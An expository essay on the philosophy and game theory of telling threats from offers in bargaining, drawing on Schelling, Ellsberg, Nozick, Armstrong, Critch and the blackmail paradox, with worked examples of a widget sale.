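# Telling threats from trade in bargaining, and how a bargaining agent should answer each

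## Why haggling looks like an exchange of threats

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. House sales and wage negotiations are bargaining, and so, on some accounts, is robbery. In *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) places such situations between pure conflict and pure cooperation, because each side prefers some agreement to none but wants better terms for itself. To get those terms, people often state what they will do if the other side refuses. A seller tells a customer, "I won't take less than $17." A robber tells a passer-by, "Pay or I'll shoot." Both speakers say that refusal will lead to an outcome the hearer dislikes, yet most people want to deal with the seller and resist the robber. Economists, philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how the two cases differ, and some doubt that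 they differ in kind.

In the widest sense, a threat is a statement that the speaker will do something the hearer dislikes unless the hearer complies. An offer is a statement that the speaker will do something the hearer wants if the hearer complies. Extortion means getting something by threatening harm. Many writers call all extortion "blackmail", though strictly the word covers only threats to reveal information.

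### A price between $10 and $20

The difficulty appears in the simplest kind of trade. A seller will sell a widget for anything above $10, and a buyer will pay anything below $20. Neither has anyone else to deal with. The $10 and $20 are their reservation prices, beyond which each would rather not trade. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 10 and the buyer gains 20 − *p*, so their gains always add up to a surplus of $10. If they fail to agree, the seller keeps the widget, the buyer keeps his money, and neither gains anything. Bargaining theorists call that pair of payoffs, here (0, 0), the disagreement point.

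A commenter on the forum post *Duller blackmail definitions* splits such a deal into two steps. In the widget example, the buyer first pays $10 for the widget and puts another $10 on the table, which leaves both parties exactly as well off as when they started. They then decide how to divide the $10 on the table.

Suppose the seller says "I won't sell for less than $17" and the buyer says "I won't pay more than $13". Each statement is a threat in the wide sense, because each speaker proposes to destroy a gain that the other wants. A demand for any other price strictly between $10 and $20 has the same form, even "I won't sell for less than $15", which would split the surplus evenly.

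A comment on *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, another forum post, generalises the point: every trade contains a game of Chicken, because either player can threaten to call the trade off unless they get the better terms. In Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The widget version looks like this, with the seller's gain first, on the assumption that they meet at $15 if both give way:

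| | Buyer gives way | Buyer holds at $13 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller gives way** | $5, $5 | $3, $7 |
| **Seller holds at $17** | $7, $3 | $0, $0 |

The seller does better to hold firm if the buyer will give way, and to give way if the buyer will hold firm. The same is true for the buyer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, points out that this problem differs from the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can agree on which outcome to aim for, and each can commit to cooperate if the other does. With the widget, any move from one price to another between $10 and $20 hurts one party, and the two disagree about which price to aim for. Offering to cooperate if the other does won't help them until they know which price counts as cooperating.

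Suppose an agent, with the robber in mind, refuses every demand that comes with a threat. As a buyer, it never gets a widget, because any seller who wants more than her $10 minimum has to make such a demand at some point. If the agent instead yields to every demand, it buys the widget for $19.99.

The ultimatum game shows both failures in their simplest form. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, say $10. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round. Haggling over the widget becomes an ultimatum game as soon as the seller can make one final offer. If she names $17, she proposes to keep $7 of the surplus and leave the buyer $3. A responder who yields to everything ends up with a cent. One who refuses all threats rejects even an equal split, since "take five or we both get nothing"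 differs from "take one or we both get nothing" only in the number. An agent that refuses all threats has the same problem as proposer, because a responder who announces "I reject anything under $5" is also making a threat, which the agent would have to defy.

### Commitment and credibility

The buyer has reason to doubt the $17, since the seller would still gain $5 at a price of $15. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes the regress that follows. Each side concedes only if it expects the other not to, and at every price in the range, at least one side would retreat if pressed. Since this reasoning doesn't determine a price, Schelling turns to tactics, above all commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one might not want to take when the time comes.

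His main example is the widget case with the prices multiplied by a thousand. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. For the widget, the equivalent is a $5 bet on a ceiling of $16. At a price of $17, the buyer would gain $3 on the widget and lose $5 on the bet, so he truly prefers to walk away. To hold a ceiling of *L*, he needs to stake at least 20 − *L*, because that is roughly what he would otherwise gain by paying a few cents more. A ceiling of $16 requires a stake of $4, and a ceiling of $11 requires $9. If the seller can see the bet and has made none herself, she can sell at the ceiling or not at all.

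Schelling acknowledges that this tactic has weaknesses. The seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. Worse, she may have committed herself too. He imagines people who bargain by letter, where a letter binds its writer once signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If a buyer's letter fixing the price at $13 crosses a seller's letter fixing it at $17, there is no sale, although both would have welcomed one. Most real commitments are less clear-cut than bets. A buyer may send an agent who has no authority to pay more, and union officials may stir up their members until the officials would lose their posts if they accepted a lower wage.

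Commitment matters because it can make a threat credible. A threat is credible if the speaker would have reason to carry it out after the hearer refused. *Credible Threats* (2025) describes non-credible threats as choices it would not be in a player's interest to carry out. If the seller merely says she will turn down $15, her threat is not credible, because refusing would cost her $5.

Schelling argues that a threat need not hurt the hearer more than the speaker. In his example, a man threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. Whether you hand it over depends on whether you think he has left himself no choice. If you believe him and act rationally, how much he would suffer doesn't matter. So the seller's $17 can still be a threat, even though without a sale at that price she loses $7 and the buyer only $3. Comparing the harms therefore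 cannot separate the haggler from the robber.

### Threats, promises and warnings

Schelling uses "threat" in a narrower sense than the one above. His threatener says he will do something that he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. A householder who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, which he would want to do anyway, Schelling proposes calling this a "warning". A warning gives the hearer true information about the speaker's incentives and can help both avoid an outcome that neither wants.

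"I won't sell for less than $10" is therefore a warning, but "I won't sell for less than $17" is not if the seller has nobody else to sell to. If a second customer would pay $17, the same sentence becomes a warning. The buyer may be unable to find out which it is. Schelling makes a related point about an example from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, in which a seller with a floor of 10 faces two buyers who would pay up to 15 and 25. The theory assumes that everyone knows these limits. Schelling objects that in ordinary life the lower bidder could not convincingly reveal his limit even if he wanted to.

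The same words can also be either a threat or an announcement. In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller imagines friends choosing a film. One of them, outvoted, says "I'm going home". The speaker may be threatening to leave unless the others change their minds, or may have just remembered leaving the oven on. For Schiller, the difference depends partly on whether the others could do something to stop the speaker from leaving. The speaker can use the ambiguity to deny having threatened anyone.

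Schelling also distinguishes a threat from an ordinary commitment. A commitment fixes what a player will do, which amounts to moving first, while a threat fixes how a player will react to someone else's move. By this test, a seller who makes a final offer of $17 has not made a threat. A responder in the ultimatum game who announces that she will reject any offer below half has made one, because she moves second and would rather have $4 than nothing. This is no objection to Schelling, who wanted to classify strategic moves and not to sort the fair from the unfair. But his definition can't be used to tell haggling from robbery, because under it a responder who insists on an equal split and a robber both make threats.

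Schelling uses "promise" to mean a commitment to the other party, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. If the buyer pays first, he has to believe that the seller will then hand over the widget. Most threats need a promise too. "Pay or I'll shoot" gives the victim no reason to pay unless he thinks that payment will prevent the shot, and Schelling remarks that a state cannot get spies to come forward by threatening relentless pursuit unless it also promises immunity to those who do. He eventually describes threat and promise as "names for different aspects of the same tactic". The offer "Pay $17 and it's yours, otherwise no deal" has both aspects.

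### Ellsberg's game

In a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) gave an early and very simple model of when to give in to a threat. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can punish or accept. His opening example is a New York bank teller. A woman passed the teller a note claiming that the glass on his ledge held acid and threatening to throw it in his face, and he gave her $3,420.

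The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, attaches illustrative numbers to the damage that the victim suffers in each case:

| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim resists** | 0 | 100 |
| **Victim complies** | 20 | 20 |

Let *q* be the probability that the threatener will punish resistance. The victim then loses 100*q* on average by resisting and 20 for certain by complying, so he should comply if *q* is greater than 1/5. Ellsberg calls this threshold the critical risk. A teller who thought there was a 3/4 chance that the woman was bluffing should still have paid, because *q* would be 1/4.

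The threatener has to push the victim's estimate of *q* above the threshold, which is difficult because carrying out the punishment usually hurts the threatener too. Ellsberg lists four ways around this. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do in their place, or be or appear irrational. The house buyer's bet is an example of a forfeit.

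The widget sale fits the same table. Suppose the seller demands $17, and the buyer thinks that if he resists and she backs down, he will get the widget for $13. Compared with that outcome, complying costs him $4 and losing the sale costs him $7. He ranks the outcomes in the same order as the teller, and he should pay if he puts the chance of her walking away above 4/7. But if he expects a successful refusal to bring the price down only to $15, complying costs $2, losing the sale costs $5, and the threshold drops to 2/5. The buyer has to measure his losses from a price that is still being haggled over, whereas everybody at the bank knows from the start that if the teller resists and the woman backs down, the bank keeps its money.

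### When the other side can predict the answer

Ellsberg's calculation starts after the threat has arrived. If the threatener can foresee the victim's answer, two kinds of decision theory give different advice. Causal decision theory chooses the act with the best consequences from now on, taking others' predictions of oneself as fixed. Suppose the seller makes one final offer of $19.99 to a buyer who follows this rule. The price is already set and refusing would lose him a cent, so he accepts. The seller named $19.99 because she foresaw this. A policy-choosing agent, as in updateless and functional decision theory, instead picks the response rule that does best given that others may predict it. "Accept anything under $20" leads a predicting seller to ask $19.99, while "accept nothing above $15" leads her to ask $15, so this buyer adopts the second rule and would stick to it even if she asked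 $19.99. A causal buyer who saw the encounter coming would gladly place Schelling's bet, but unlike the policy-choosing buyer, he needs the bet to commit himself, and he must place it before the seller makes her prediction.

Choosing by policy helps only against someone who adjusts to the policy. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* asks what such an agent should do in a $10 ultimatum game against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock will not adjust, so the agent's best option seems to be to accept the remaining $1, but then a player who can pass for a rock gets $9. The same discussion includes an unresolved doubt about whether choosing by policy prevents threats. Two agents that both choose by policy can also fail to reach a deal, because, as a comment on *The Game Theory of Blackmail* observes, every game between them becomes a simultaneous choice between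 complete policies. If the buyer's policy is to pay no more than $13 and the seller's is to accept no less than $17, the widget isn't sold.

### Two separate questions

A common piece of advice in these forum debates is never to respond to blackmail. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* contains the obvious objection that this advice relies mostly on intuition to sort cases into blackmail and trade. The advice also combines the question of what makes a statement a threat, in some sense that fits the robber and not the seller, with the question of how to respond. Classifying a statement as a threat or a trade doesn't always determine the right response. The teller faced a threat by anyone's definition, and on Casselman's numbers he may well have been right to pay. The buyer who turns down $19.99 may also be right, even though most people would call that offer a trade.

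The textbook definition of a threat is an act that benefits the speaker only if it changes the hearer's behaviour. This covers the robber, but it also covers the seller who turns down $15 for a widget in the hope of getting $17. Another test is whether the speaker proposes to leave the hearer worse off than he would otherwise have been. The robber plainly does, but the seller does not, because a buyer who is refused has no widget and no less money, just as when he arrived. The exception is a buyer who had some claim to a sale at a reasonable price.

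## A threat as a proposal that leaves you worse off than a baseline

Robert Nozick gave the worse-off test its standard form in his 1969 article "Coercion". As Kiener summarises it in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions depend on what the person's resulting situation is compared with, which Nozick called the baseline.

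By this definition the robber makes a threat and the seller does not, because a customer who refuses is no worse off than before he met the seller. We don't need to know how much either speaker would suffer by carrying out the statement, which was the difficulty with comparing harms. The definition also explains why the victim wishes he had never met the robber, while a buyer who pays $17 is glad he met the seller, even though he may wish he had paid $13.

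Many later writers followed Nozick. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls their accounts "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by the change in the hearer's situation. Measuring that change requires a baseline.

Vladimir Nesov reached a similar definition from decision theory in his 2010 post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. In blackmail, by which he means any extortion, another agent's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, which is what would have happened had that agent decided otherwise. One of the two options is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for you than the proposed deal. Nesov wanted the distinction because an agent that refuses threats but welcomes trade has to know which it is facing. Without a default for comparison, the agent can't tell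 someone who benefits it from someone who merely refrains from harming it, for example by not blowing up its car.

Nesov was not satisfied with his own definition, because the default is out of reach by the time you have to answer a threat. Once Ellsberg's bank teller had the note, he could only pay or risk the acid. If we look only at those two payoffs, his choice resembles the customer's, because both hand over money to get something better than they would get by refusing. Under the baseline view, an agent therefore has to base its decision on a situation that can no longer occur. One commenter replied that the blackmailer could have left you alone, and might have done so had he known you would resist. That is a good reply, but it relies more on the blackmailer's incentives than on the baseline.

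### A game tree with a default in it

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Duller blackmail definitions*, has put the idea into a game tree. The speaker moves first, and either leaves the default alone or makes a threat. The hearer then surrenders or resists. If he resists, the speaker either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong's conditions for extortion are these:

- Surrender is the speaker's best outcome. Otherwise the threat has no point.
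- Surrender is worse for the hearer than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the speaker than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the hearer than the default.

Armstrong distinguishes extortion from a mere threat by the last condition. In his view, trade negotiations are full of mere threats because each side keeps hinting that it will walk away.

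The table gives the payoffs needed to check the conditions for two hearers, the bank teller (using Casselman's figures) and a widget buyer whose seller insists on $17.

| | Teller | Buyer, if the default is no sale | Buyer, if the default is a sale at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 0 | $0 | $5 |
| **Hearer surrenders** | −20 | $3 | $3 |
| **Hearer resists, speaker acts** | −100 | $0 | $0 |

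If the default is no sale, the seller's ultimatum meets only the first condition, because the buyer gains by surrendering and both of them are back where they started if she walks away. Suppose instead that they would have settled on $15 if she had not made the ultimatum. If he surrenders, she gets $7 and he gets $3. By default, or if she backs down, each gets $5. If she walks away, neither gets anything. All four conditions now hold, so the same ultimatum is extortion.

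The fourth condition also rules out less than it seems to, because any threat that succeeds, is fully believed and meets the second condition will meet the fourth as well. Someone who gives in to a threat he fully believes must prefer surrender to the punishment, so if surrender is already worse for him than the default, the punishment must be worse still. The choice of default keeps haggling from counting as extortion, and the tree takes that choice as given.

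Armstrong does not equate extortion with unfairness, since people can extort fair treatment. Many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion if the default is that customers keep shopping where they always have.

### The state of affairs before the talks began

In the comments on *Duller blackmail definitions*, Richard Kennaway argues that the zero point is an objective fact, not a choice. It is the situation before the negotiation, which everyone involved knows. In Armstrong's running example, a Baron threatens to publish a Countess's letters to him. Before he spoke, she had both her reputation and her money, and now she must lose one of them, whereas a shopkeeper's offer takes away none of the customer's existing options.

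Armstrong objected that a seller who commits herself to refusing low bids also makes the buyer worse off than he would have been without the commitment. He gave an extreme case in which someone owns the only thing that can save a civilisation and has committed to refusing any price below 99.9% of everything it has. Kennaway answered that such a commitment leaves the buyer no worse off than if the talks had never opened. That seems right for two strangers in a shop, but by the same test the demand on the civilisation is also an offer. One can accept that and still think the price monstrous, so classing a proposal as an offer does not settle whether to resist it.

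The test is harder to apply when the parties already have dealings with each other. In another of Armstrong's cases, two parties have agreed on a car for £100, and both assumed it would be black. One then demands more. It is unclear whether the status quo is a black car, a green car or just a car. Kennaway calls this an easy case, because the party demanding more is breaking the contract. That verdict is sensible, but he reached it by asking what the two owed each other, and could not have reached it just by looking at the state of the world before the demand.

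Nesov raised a different problem. Suppose a landslide is already heading for your uninsured house when the talks begin, and a neighbour with a digger offers to divert it for a fee. This is plainly an offer, yet if you refuse, you will lose the house. So the baseline has to be a forecast, not your situation when the talks begin. But a forecast must also cover what the other party will do, and Nesov asks what distinguishes the landslide from an opponent whose decisions are just as predictable.

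Kennaway replied to examples of this kind, "Look at any border closely enough and it will look blurry," and added that we can still draw borders. That answer would be fair if the problem arose only in contrived cases about cars and landslides, but it also arises in a case where almost nobody doubts who is wronging whom.

### What normally happens and what ought to happen

Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons that have nothing to do with what the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave does A. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what one would normally expect to happen, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires. The two agree in the robber's case, since people normally don't shoot passers-by and also ought not to, but they conflict in the slave's case. The slave would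 normally be beaten tomorrow, so sparing him in return for A improves on the statistical baseline, and the proposal is an offer by that standard. But the owner morally ought not to beat him at all, or own him. The proposal is therefore a threat relative to the moral baseline, because the slave must do A to get something he should have had anyway.

According to Kiener, Nozick settled the conflict by asking which course of events the hearer prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, presents the rule a little differently, with Nozick's word "expected" covering both what we predict and what morality requires, and morality usually taking precedence when the two differ. The owner is still making a threat under this version. But a rule based on preference has an awkward consequence, because hearers will tend to prefer whichever course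 of events treats them better. For example, a customer used to paying $13 prefers that the price stay at $13.

Harry Frankfurt objected on these grounds to using the normal course of events as the baseline. In his example, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) reports, a merchant raises his prices. His customers are now worse off than they were, but he has only made them a worse offer. So the statistical baseline wrongly counts the merchant's higher price as a threat and the slave owner's demand as an offer. It also lets an owner make his next demand count as an offer by first beating the slave on enough mornings that the beatings become normal.

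David Zimmerman kept the statistical baseline but added a second way to coerce. He argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is actively keeping the hearer out of a better situation, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. This would make the slave owner's proposal coercive. But if some offers are coercive, telling threats from offers is no longer enough to tell coercion from trade.

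A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gave a case that tests the moral baseline. A child is drowning in a pond, and a man who could easily pull him out tells you that he will do so only for $1,000. If he has a duty to rescue the child, the proposal is a threat, because his refusal would leave matters worse than they ought to be. Another commenter agreed, saying that the default is to save the child because that is what a person should do. The statistical baseline gives no clear answer, because most passers-by may rescue children for free while this man may always charge.

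Whether a proposal is a threat then depends largely on how far duties extend. In an example from Jeffrie Murphy that Berman discusses, the parents of a dying boy want to buy him the last available baseball signed by Babe Ruth, and its owner asks for $6,000, all the money they have. The owner presumably has no duty to give the ball away, so on the moral baseline he is making a hard offer. If he has a duty to sell at a fair price, he is making a threat. The same goes for the widget at $17. Some people would extend the duty further. A commenter on Nesov's post recalls that nineteenth-century railways made third-class benches uncomfortable on purpose so that passengers would pay for second class, and suggests that people resent this because they think anyone who can benefit you without losing anything himself ought to do it. On that principle, nearly every seller who holds out for more than her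 minimum price is threatening her customers.

### What would have happened had the two never met

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, used a baseline that seems to need neither statistics nor a full list of duties. Under his "Lockean proviso", people who want to cooperate may not worsen one another's situation, except where they must to avoid worsening their own. To worsen someone's situation is to leave them worse off than if the two of you had never interacted. I worsen your situation if I push you into a pond, but not if I walk past while you are drowning in one, since you would have drowned without me.

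This fits the thought that a victim would rather never have met his robber. It also distinguishes an insurer from a protection racket, since both may vividly describe what a fire would do to your shop, but only the racket would start one. And it counts the slave owner's proposal as a threat, because without him there would be no beatings.

Gauthier's baseline also improves on Kennaway's, which is the situation just before the proposal. In one example, a castaway beats a much weaker one until he grows vegetables for him, then proposes to stop the beatings if the weaker man will work willingly. Both gain compared with how things stood before the proposal, so it counts as an offer under Kennaway's test. Gauthier compares it with the weaker man's life alone on the island, which makes it a threat. The disagreement point in John Nash's theory of bargaining raises a similar question about whether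 a power to harm should count.

The three baselines now give the following verdicts.

| Proposal | What normally happens | What ought to happen | Had they never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay or I'll shoot" | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| A widget for $17 | Offer, unless the usual price is lower | Offer, unless there is a duty to sell for less | Offer |
| No beating tomorrow if the slave does A | Offer | Threat | Threat |
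| $1,000 to save the child | Depends on whose habits count | Threat | Offer |

Many people will reject the last entry in the last column. The proviso also raises a problem of principle, because Gauthier wanted rules that a purely self-interested bargainer would accept, and the strong castaway has no obvious reason to give up an advantage he has won by force. The proviso seems to be a small moral assumption that the parties must accept before they start bargaining. It is also hard to apply to people who already depend on one another. We can imagine how a castaway would live alone, but it is much harder to say what a company's workforce would have had if the company had never existed.

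### Does a moral baseline assume the answer?

If every workable baseline contains some morality, it may be better to say so openly. Alan Wertheimer did this in 1987 with what Kiener calls a two-pronged theory. The theory requires that the proposal be wrongful and that the hearer be morally entitled to give in. For most theorists of this type, a proposal is wrongful if carrying it out would leave the hearer worse off than the moral baseline. As for the second requirement, a person may be entitled to damage a car because someone has threatened to cut off his arm, but he is not entitled to kill because someone has threatened to trample his flowers.

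Accounts of this sort match many ordinary judgments. "Sleep with me or I'll fire you" is coercive, while "Do your job or I'll fire you" is not, though the employer threatens the same thing both times. Critics reply that these accounts are circular. If we must first establish that the employer's first demand is wrongful in order to call it coercive, then its being coercive can't explain why it is wrongful. Critics also point out that most people would say a police officer who says "Drop the gun or I'll shoot" is coercing the gunman, even if the officer is fully justified.

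The circularity matters more for some uses of the concept than for others. A judge who already knows the parties' duties can use a moral baseline to decide whether a contract was voluntary. According to *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. But a moral baseline won't help two people who disagree about what they owe each other, because each will set it by his own view of those duties. A commenter on Nesov's post gives the example of a firefighters' strike, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

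### Disputed defaults

Armstrong gives several cases in which the parties disagree about the default itself. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the default for the Americans was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, so they saw the Soviets as recklessly changing the status quo. For the Soviets, the default was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once the American navy had blockaded the island and Soviet ships were sailing towards it, the expected outcome was arguably nuclear war. Compared with that baseline, meeting almost any demand would have left both sides better off, so practically nothing could count as extortion.

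A pay cut raises the same dispute on a smaller scale. The union says that decent pay is long-standing company policy. Management says that the default is a profitable company, which in a shrinking industry requires lower pay. A strike defends the status quo if the union is right about the default, and holds the company to ransom if management is right. If the two sides then agree on the outline of a deal, it is unclear whether that outline becomes the new default, which would make reopening it a threat.

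The United States and China had a dispute of this kind in October 2025. On 9 October, China announced wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The next day President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, to start on 1 November. American officials took that year's trade truce as the status quo and said that China had broken it. China's commerce ministry complained that the United States had been adding restrictions since the last round of talks, including a late-September extension of its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The tariff was therefore a response to a threat under the American baseline but a threat under the Chinese one. At the end of the month the two governments suspended the disputed export measures for a year, and the new tariff never took effect.

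Negotiators also try to shift the baseline while they talk. One might say, "I'm happy with this, but once our army arrives I may not be able to control it," which sounds like a warning about what will happen anyway. If the hearer accepts it as a warning, the army's attack becomes the baseline, and a promise to hold the army back counts as a favour.

Armstrong's next case has no history that could supply a baseline. One person has all the water and another has all the food, and both will die unless they trade. If the default is that both die, the owner of the water can demand nearly all the food and still be making an offer. But neither would let that happen, so perhaps the default is a trade that keeps both alive, and any demand for more than that trade gives is a threat. Both baselines are odd, since the first is an outcome that will never occur and the second treats an agreement nobody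 has made yet as the state of affairs before bargaining. People may be measuring from the division they expect each other to expect, a focal point that serves as a hidden baseline.

Armstrong's last case is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a large sum. This looks like blackmail, but perhaps the couple happened to be in the background of a picture of something else, and he is charging for the trouble of suppressing it. Perhaps he spends his time where couples meet in secret because the extra money is good. Or perhaps he has no such intention, but photographers who work elsewhere go out of business, leaving only those like him. Armstrong takes such cases to show that norms create defaults. He adds that agreeing on some default may matter more than agreeing on the right one, because people can adjust to any default they know.

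### Property and boundaries

Law is the most developed system of agreed defaults. As Armstrong concedes to Kennaway in *Duller blackmail definitions*, much of it consists of ownership and contract rules that set where a negotiation starts. A shopkeeper selling you a watch and a thief selling you back your own watch both let you pay and have the watch or keep your money and go without. Only the thief is making a threat, because the watch is already yours. Property rights are clear for goods like watches, but Armstrong doubts that they come from any deeper definition, and cites intellectual property as an area where the law has had difficulty.

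In 1923 the lawyer Robert Hale objected that property is itself coercive, since a factory owner can keep others out only because the state will use force on his behalf. If so, property cannot supply a neutral baseline for telling coercion from trade. *Are Markets Coercive?* replies that the state also enforces people's rights over their own bodies, so by Hale's reasoning someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. This is a strong objection to removing all rights from the baseline. But the essay also criticizes the libertarian position that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, because it builds a moral judgment into the concept. Property settles the baseline for people who accept the existing distribution of rights, but that distribution is often what they are bargaining over.

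Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, looks for a baseline that depends less on law. He starts from the fact that the standard axioms determine a person's utility function only up to scale and shift: if *u* describes your preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Your preferences therefore don't mark any outcome as zero, and theories of bargaining supply one by assuming a fixed disagreement point. Critch objects that what happens after talks fail can depend on what people did during them, so the fallback is fixed only if something protects it. For example, if a business partner threatens you, you may have him arrested instead of going home.

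His candidate is a boundary, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. To find the fallback, he proposes first asking whether a physical boundary already separates the parties and is strong enough to hold. If not, he asks whether a social convention protects it. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which side they would be on.

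This approach handles the robber well, since he proposes to shoot through his victim's skin, while the seller proposes only to keep her own widget. It also explains why "go home and mind your own business" is such a natural default. Other cases remain hard. Soviet missiles in Cuba crossed no American border. A photographer in a public park crosses no physical boundary, so how to judge him depends on conventions about private information, or on a hypothetical agreement about what those conventions should be. In wars, as Critch notes, the parties are often fighting over where the new boundary will be. Nesov suggests in a comment that when a bargain fails, the parties may push past one boundary and bargain again from a tighter, less comfortable one. There would then be a series of fallbacks rather than a single baseline.

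### The paradox of blackmail

In law, this problem has arisen most often as blackmail in the strict sense. *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* (Levy, 2007) gives the standard case. A man with photographs of your affair says he will send them to your wife, friends, neighbours and boss unless you pay him $1,000. If he obtained the pictures legally, he may lawfully send them, and it is lawful to ask someone for money. But in New York and many other places, combining the two is a crime.

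Berman explains why blackmail is puzzling. Normally, a conditional threat is permissible if the threatened act is permissible, which he calls bargaining, and impermissible if the act is impermissible, which is extortion. But blackmail is an impermissible threat to do something permissible. Nuclear deterrence may be the reverse, a permissible threat to do something impermissible. Blackmail is a problem for a moral baseline because if an acquaintance is free to tell a wife about her husband's affair, telling her leaves the husband no worse off than morality requires. By that baseline, an acquaintance who asks for $10,000 to keep quiet is only offering to sell his silence.

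One response is to question whether disclosure is permissible. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, argues that in many cases the threatened act is unlawful, though not necessarily criminal, so the blackmailer is an ordinary extortionist. Berman's example is a threat to reveal that a man is gay, where most people would think the revelation itself wrong. This argument makes the moral baseline work for those cases, but not for the adulterer's. The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted this and concluded that adultery blackmail should be legal. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard went further and would have legalised blackmail in general, on the grounds that it involves no violence against person or property. Both positions are consistent, but they conflict with an intuition that most people hold firmly.

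Others set the baseline earlier. The legal economists Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Schectman start before the blackmailer knows the secret. In their example, he spends $200 to find it and collects $300 for keeping it quiet. His victim ends up $300 poorer with the secret still safe, and the $200 is a loss to society. By this baseline, Armstrong's photographer who lurks where couples meet is a blackmailer. A photographer who catches the couple by accident has spent nothing on looking for them, and Berman doubts that the economists ever found a good reason to punish him.

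Nozick's notion of an "unproductive exchange", from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also covers the accidental photographer, because its baseline is a world without the other party. If your neighbour wants to build something ugly on his land and you pay him not to, the exchange is productive, even though you might prefer that he didn't exist. If he drew up the plans only to get you to pay him not to build, the exchange is unproductive, because you are paying to avoid something that wouldn't have troubled you without the prospect of payment. Berman thinks this is too broad a test for threats. Suppose a colleague announces that his daughter is selling Girl Scout cookies, and you buy four boxes you don't want for $16 to protect your standing in the office. He hasn't threatened you, even though you would rather he had never mentioned the cookies.

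Several writers explain the crime of blackmail without a baseline. Levy compares it to stalking and harassment, which the law punishes because they cause great fear and anxiety. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, attributes the wrong to the unequal power one person gains over another. Westen explains the cases that remain paradoxical by the blackmailer's purpose of inflicting harm. Berman also appeals to motives and beliefs. He argues that the same disclosure can be right or wrong depending on why someone makes it, and that a demand for money is evidence of that person's reason. An acquaintance who would stay silent for $10,000 is probably not acting out of concern for the wife.

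Scott Altman's baseline is what the speaker would have done if he had been unable to make the proposal. Suppose an acquaintance asks a husband to pay for his silence. If the acquaintance would have said nothing had he been unable to ask, he is charging for a silence that the husband would have had for free, and Altman counts that as coercion so long as the benefit is important to the person paying. Berman tests this with a man who is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a well-known collector walks up. The man asks the collector for $100, though he would gladly have given the mower away if a local law had forbidden the sale. Altman can answer that a lawnmower isn't important. But the collector may need this model to complete the work of a lifetime, and it would still be strange to say that the man had coerced him by asking for $100.

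## A threat as an act that pays only if it changes your behaviour

Altman's baseline is what the speaker would do with no prospect of payment. Game theorists also define threats by the speaker's incentives, but they don't name a baseline. In Philip Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy*, a threat is a statement of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", where Y harms both the hearer and the speaker. Klein and O'Flaherty's *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (1993) belongs to the same tradition, and *Credible Threats* credits them with formalising some of Schelling's ideas.

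### Harm to both sides

The textbook definition compares two things the speaker might do after the hearer has done X. If *H* is the hearer's payoff and *S* the speaker's, "if you do X, I will do Y" is a threat when

*H*(X, Y) < *H*(X, not Y) and *S*(X, Y) < *S*(X, not Y).

The first inequality makes Y a punishment. The second means the speaker has no use for Y except as pressure. For the threat to work, the hearer must believe it, and Y must hurt him more than X benefits him. If Y would benefit the speaker, she can't threaten with it in this sense, because the hearer will expect her to do it anyway. She can promise not to do Y if he complies, but that means giving up the benefit.

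Schelling (1980) makes the same distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A firm that says it will cut its price if its competitor does is only reporting its own incentives. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour has no incentive to strike, either before or after the company refuses. But it has an incentive to bind itself to strike if the company refuses, because if the threat works, the union won't have to strike.

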